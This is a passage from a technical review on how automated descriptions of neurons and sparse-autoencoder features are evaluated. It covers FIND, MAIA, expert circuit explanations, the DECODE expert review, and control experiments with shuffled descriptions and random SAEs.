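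### Right about the input, wrong about the output

The same words often can't describe both what activates a feature and its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a language model feature that fires on the word "primary". When strongly amplified, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature made the model write about hair, though "hair" was not among the words that activated it most.

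Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, one for how closely its associated words matched the words that activated it and one for how closely they matched the words it promoted. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in early layers mostly reflected the input, and those in late layers mostly affected the output. This makes sense, because a model has to process its input before it can produce an output.

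Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a vision study, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They used CLIP-Dissect to label 65,536 SAE features from CLIP, then set each feature to a fixed value while the vision-language model LLaVA processed a white image, and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed. A feature labelled "dishwasher" produced "dishwasher", but one labelled "file cabinet" produced "fax", and one labelled "plant" produced "fruit".

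Kulkarni and colleagues compared features whose labels fitted their activations better than average with the remaining features. In the first group, 49% produced words closer to their labels than average, compared with 41% in the second. A label's fit to the images is therefore a weak predictor of its fit to the output. The comparison is crude, since "fruit" is not a bad answer for a plant feature and a one-word answer can't show much detail.

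Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature that fires on business competition and promotes "war", separately tested descriptions of what activates a language model's feature and what the feature promotes. To test the first kind, they had a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. To test the second kind, they amplified the feature while the model containing it continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. The description passed if a judge could match it to the correct one of the three sets of texts.

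Each kind of description, input-based or output-based, usually did better on its own kind of test, often by a wide margin. To obtain the output-based descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues either calculated which words a feature's direction promotes or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. An explainer then summarized the words.

They also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that passed both tests. In 41% the descriptions were similar. In 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results. For the model Gemma-2, combining them improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. A useful description of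 the "war" feature would therefore cover both its input and its output.

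## How do we know that a test of descriptions works?

People usually check a measuring instrument on something whose value they already know. This is hard with a test of descriptions because nobody knows the right description of a typical hidden unit. If "dog faces" scores 0.8, the description may be good or the test may be lenient. Oikarinen and colleagues solved part of the problem by testing scoring formulas on damaged marks and on units with known labels. But a complete test also involves a judge and a choice of images. To check the whole test, researchers have used units they built themselves, explanations by experts, and deliberately wrong controls.

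### Units built to a specification

If someone builds a unit to respond to stripes, its right description is "stripes". Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions with known answers, all of which take text or numbers as input. The ones most like a neuron take a word and return a number for how closely it relates to a hidden concept, such as "road transport". They run on a language model, Vicuna-13B, with instructions to answer 1 if the word fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers, the function returns

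$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

There are 140 of these functions, and 60 more that respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.

An agent has to work out a function's concept by trying words. When the concept was "road transport", the function returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and almost 0 for "boat". GPT-4, which had tried these words, concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is slightly too broad, since trains also run on the ground.

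The scoring method in *FIND* could easily miss this mistake. A judge model receives the description and three words, one that fits the true concept and two taken from other functions, and picks the word that best fits the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. If the other two words are "skiing" and "GPU", the description "ground transportation" will lead the judge to the right word as well as "road transport" would. So knowing the right answer isn't enough if the comparison with it is lenient. GPT-4's descriptions of functions that rearrange letters scored 82% on a similar multiple-choice test, but the code it wrote for those functions matched their outputs only 23% of the time. Part of this gap is because code has to be exact.

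Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed an exception, such as when a function names the capital of every country except those in one region. GPT-4 is now very old, so the failure rate doesn't show what current agents can do. The comparison between ways of working will probably stay valid for longer. The table gives the scores for functions with a hidden concept. The examples were ten words, two of which were related to the concept.

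| Model | Agent chooses its own words | Model gets examples only | Agent starts from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Agents without examples tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids. This result comes from text, but Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence for images in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA did best when it could use both top-activating photographs and images it had generated, and worse with only one.

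The evaluation of MAIA also used 85 artificial vision units built from two existing models. Grounded DINO finds whatever a text names in an image, and SAM outlines it. A unit's activation is Grounded DINO's confidence that the thing is present. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash, like the neuron that fires on grass near animals.

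Crowd workers saw a unit's true label with two descriptions and chose the one that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and human experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. They preferred MAIA's description to the experts' 53% of the time, on the quarter of the units that the experts had described. That quarter was only about 21 units, so 53% is best treated as a tie. The paper gives margins of error of 0.1 percentage points or less, which would normally require around a million judgments. These preferences don't show how often the preferred description was correct.

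The artificial units are more useful for checking a test that researchers also want to use on trained units. Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 use the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts to write prompts for images that should or should not activate a unit. They pooled the prompts, and another copy of GPT-4 chose the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers then generated images from the chosen prompts and measured the unit's activation. Pooling makes the test harder, because if a unit responds to trains and dogs, a description that mentions only trains may score lower on a dog image that another description suggested.

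On the artificial units, this test ranked MAIA ahead of MILAN and about level with the experts. Crowd workers who could see the true labels had ranked them the same way. This agreement gives some reason to trust the test when it produces a similar ranking for trained units. But it covers only three sources of descriptions, and a test can rank them correctly and still score broad descriptions too highly. A stricter check would compare the score of the true label "dog with a leash" with the scores of broader versions such as "dog" and "animal".

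### Does success carry over to trained units?

Failure on artificial units probably predicts performance on trained units better than success does. A program that can't identify a unit that responds to stripes is unlikely to identify a messier one. But every artificial unit has a good short description, because Grounded DINO has to find its concept from a phrase. A trained unit may respond to rows of thin, jointed shapes, or to something no one has a word for.

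The evidence on trained units is mixed. In *Beyond Top Activations*, MAIA did no better than simpler programs, and on the first run it returned no description for about 10 of 100 ResNet-50 units and about 20 of 100 vision transformer units. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different scores, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much performance drops.

A more encouraging result comes from a classifier of dog breeds. In its training images, each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. Rott Shaham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on those 22 units and tested it on images with different combinations of breed and background. It was 83.7% accurate, compared with 78.6% for units chosen using MILAN and 73.1% for the original model. This check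 works on trained units because it requires knowing the correct breeds, not the correct descriptions of the units. But it only tests whether dogs can be separated from backgrounds, which is easier than describing a unit precisely.

Success on artificial data can also depend on how simple the data are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated lists of numbers from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs to recover those directions. When all the directions were equally common, one type of SAE, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and three other types found 7% to 9%. On a real language model, SAEs of all four types did about as well with random parts as when fully trained. The artificial data contained neither words nor pictures, so there is no obvious reason image models would avoid this problem.

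### When experts supply the right answer

Expert explanations have the advantage of describing trained models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined how well these explanations work as a standard for language models. They took six published analyses of *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a task together, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5 then judged which of the published explanations each description matched.

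The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments. A score based only on final answers does not measure how good the experiments were.

It also can't distinguish explanations found through experiments from remembered ones. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the circuits without giving it any results, it listed individual components by layer and number, with their published roles. Claude had never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis. Most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper and matched the published roles imperfectly, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it remembered the circuit. GPT-5 remembered this circuit too. For some other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism without any experiments.

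To find out whether Claude used the evidence, the researchers blended the real experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the blend, and then it fell sharply. So memory can't fully explain Claude's accuracy. It is less clear why accuracy held up before that point, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have recovered the pattern from the remaining real results.

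The experts could also be wrong. One component had been published as a "previous-token head", which attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this result would lose points for disagreeing with the experts. The original label came from a study of one task, and a component can play a role in that task without playing it everywhere. The label may therefore be incomplete, which is still a problem for a test that treats it as the full answer.

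For images, the risk of memorization depends on the unit. Olah and colleagues' account of InceptionV1 and the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS have been public for years, so a current model may have seen them in training. A newly trained SAE has no published descriptions for the model to memorize. Guessing is a risk in both cases, because "dog faces" is a sensible guess for many late units in an ImageNet classifier. Researchers could measure this risk by asking the explainer for descriptions without showing it any images. The problem of incomplete expert accounts also applies to images, where people looking at the same photographs often name different things.

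As an alternative to expert answers, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two attention heads and measured how much the model's output changed. If two heads do the same job, the swap should change little. They used this to score how well an agent had sorted heads into groups, with higher scores meaning that heads are more similar within groups than between them. Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The method could also work for vision transformers, since they have attention heads. But it tests only the grouping, so the score would stay the same if someone exchanged the descriptions of two groups.

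### Experts reviewing automatic descriptions

Experts can also judge descriptions written by a program. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this and tried it on 16,384 SAE features from the language model Gemma-2-9b. Three language models had described each feature. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience reviewed a sample in three-hour sessions, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the remaining features.

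The experts first compared pairs of features that add similar directions to the model's representation. One feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and its partner fired on "state". Each feature looked sensible alone, but comparing their examples suggested that the first covers every "sta" word except "state", an exception with no apparent meaning. A test of the first feature's description could have revealed this exception only if it included "state". The expert could not try that word because the tool shows a fixed set of examples, and one of the three experts later asked for a way to enter new text.

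Image features can have the same fault, because the way SAEs are trained encourages them to split concepts. Gu and colleagues' two features from the first section, one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density, also looked almost identical until someone compared them. But the difference between them was meaningful, so they needed better descriptions rather than a better SAE.

After working through the pairs, the experts judged whether the descriptions of single features fitted the examples. One expert read the suggested descriptions first. For one feature the suggestion was "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way. The other two experts, who usually read the examples first, showed no such pattern. This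 is a case study, not an experiment, because the expert chose the order and may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, it shows that a suggestion can make a reviewer too strict as well as too lenient.

Anchoring is likely with images too, because a rater who reads "stripes" will look for stripes, and most photographs contain some. In the crowd ratings of CLIP-Dissect, for example, workers saw a unit's top images together with its description.

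Kim and colleagues recommend that reviewers look at the evidence before they see any suggestion, that several experts judge borderline cases, and that they record their decisions in a shared codebook of examples. The first recommendation is easy to adopt for images, because raters can write their own guess before they see the description.

The numerical evidence for using several experts is weaker than it first seems. To measure accuracy, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 233 features that at least one expert had reviewed by hand. The score is F1 averaged over the tool's five categories.

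| Source of the labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier filling gaps | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's own labels, without the classifier | 0.60 to 0.65 |

Three experts together scored about the same as each did alone on the features they had personally reviewed. Adding experts helped mainly because their labels replaced the classifier's, which scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Only 33 features had more than one expert label, so voting had little chance to help. The reference labels also aren't an independent standard, because the researcher consulted Claude's reasons before making final decisions, which could cause the same anchoring.

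The study shows that the automatic scores alone often fail to recognize features with no coherent pattern. Of the features that the reference labels put in this group, the scores classified 58% as well explained and identified only 10% correctly. In their sessions, the experts correctly identified 67% to 87%. The exact numbers depend on the tool's default cutoffs, but an image test could make the same error if it relied only on whether a judge can separate activating images from random ones.

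### Controls that ought to fail

Researchers can use a control to check a test without knowing the right answer. They replace part of what is being tested with something that should score badly, run the same test, and compare the scores. The meaning of a high control score depends on what they replaced.

| Control | What a nearly equal score shows |
|---|---|
| Each unit gets another unit's description | The test hardly measures whether a description fits its unit |
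| Random directions, with new descriptions written for them | A good description doesn't show that a unit is special |
| SAEs with random parts, with new descriptions | A good description doesn't show that training found the model's real features |

The first control is the most direct check on a test, and it takes little extra work because the descriptions already exist. Shuffled descriptions are better for this than random words because they have the same style and length as the real ones. They also expose vague descriptions. A program that calls every unit "depictions" can match human descriptions well, as an earlier section explained, but shuffling its answers changes nothing, so the real and shuffled scores are equal. Huang and colleagues' descriptions of text neurons passed this check.

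Passing this control is only a minimum, because a description of a random other unit is usually so wrong that even a lenient test will reject it. A harder version would give each unit the description of its closest neighbour, such as "state" for the feature that fires on other "sta" words. If the score barely falls, the test can't distinguish similar units, although it may still distinguish a unit for dogs from one for cars.

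Random directions test a different claim. The top-activating images for a random direction in a layer may well have something in common. A correct description of what they share deserves a high score, but that score isn't evidence that the direction matters to the model. For images, whether random directions do as well as real units depends on the test. Network Dissection, for example, found far fewer distinct concepts in random mixtures of units than in the units themselves.

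The SAE controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* look more alarming at first. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE, and another copy used each description to sort 100 texts by whether they activate the feature. Half of the texts did activate it, so guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs of one type scored 0.90, and a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88.

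That version restricted only the decoder. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, could learn freely. Since the descriptions are claims about what activates a feature, it is not surprising that they were still accurate. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the test did detect randomness in the encoder, the part that the descriptions are about.

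The decoder restriction was also looser than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given target. A direction that moves as far as the rule allows can then reach a similarity of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with that target. This is far from a match, but it is also far from random.

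The result still undermines the common argument that an SAE must have found the model's real features because people can describe them. The researchers present it as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. An accurate description may still describe an arbitrary piece of the model, which matters to anyone using descriptions to decide what to switch off. The test is also lenient, because random texts rarely contain close counterexamples, so it could miss a real difference between the two kinds of SAE.

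All of these scores come from language models. For images, the same paper compares trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP with SAEs that have entirely random weights. The researchers looked at photographs that activated each feature to different degrees. In two of the layers, some trained features had a clearer theme than the random ones, but in the other two, many trained features were ambiguous as well. The researchers judged this by eye and calculated no scores, so it is weak evidence either way. Klotz and colleagues did calculate scores for images. Their own measures separated trained SAEs from an untrained one, but the monosemanticity score did not.

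Random image features may be easier to describe than random text features. CLIP places similar images close together, so the images that score highest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. If so, a test that uses only top-activating images would give random features good scores. A test that also includes similar images that don't activate the feature would be harder to pass. Someone could check this by writing new descriptions for the trained and random CLIP features and having judges score them without knowing which were which.
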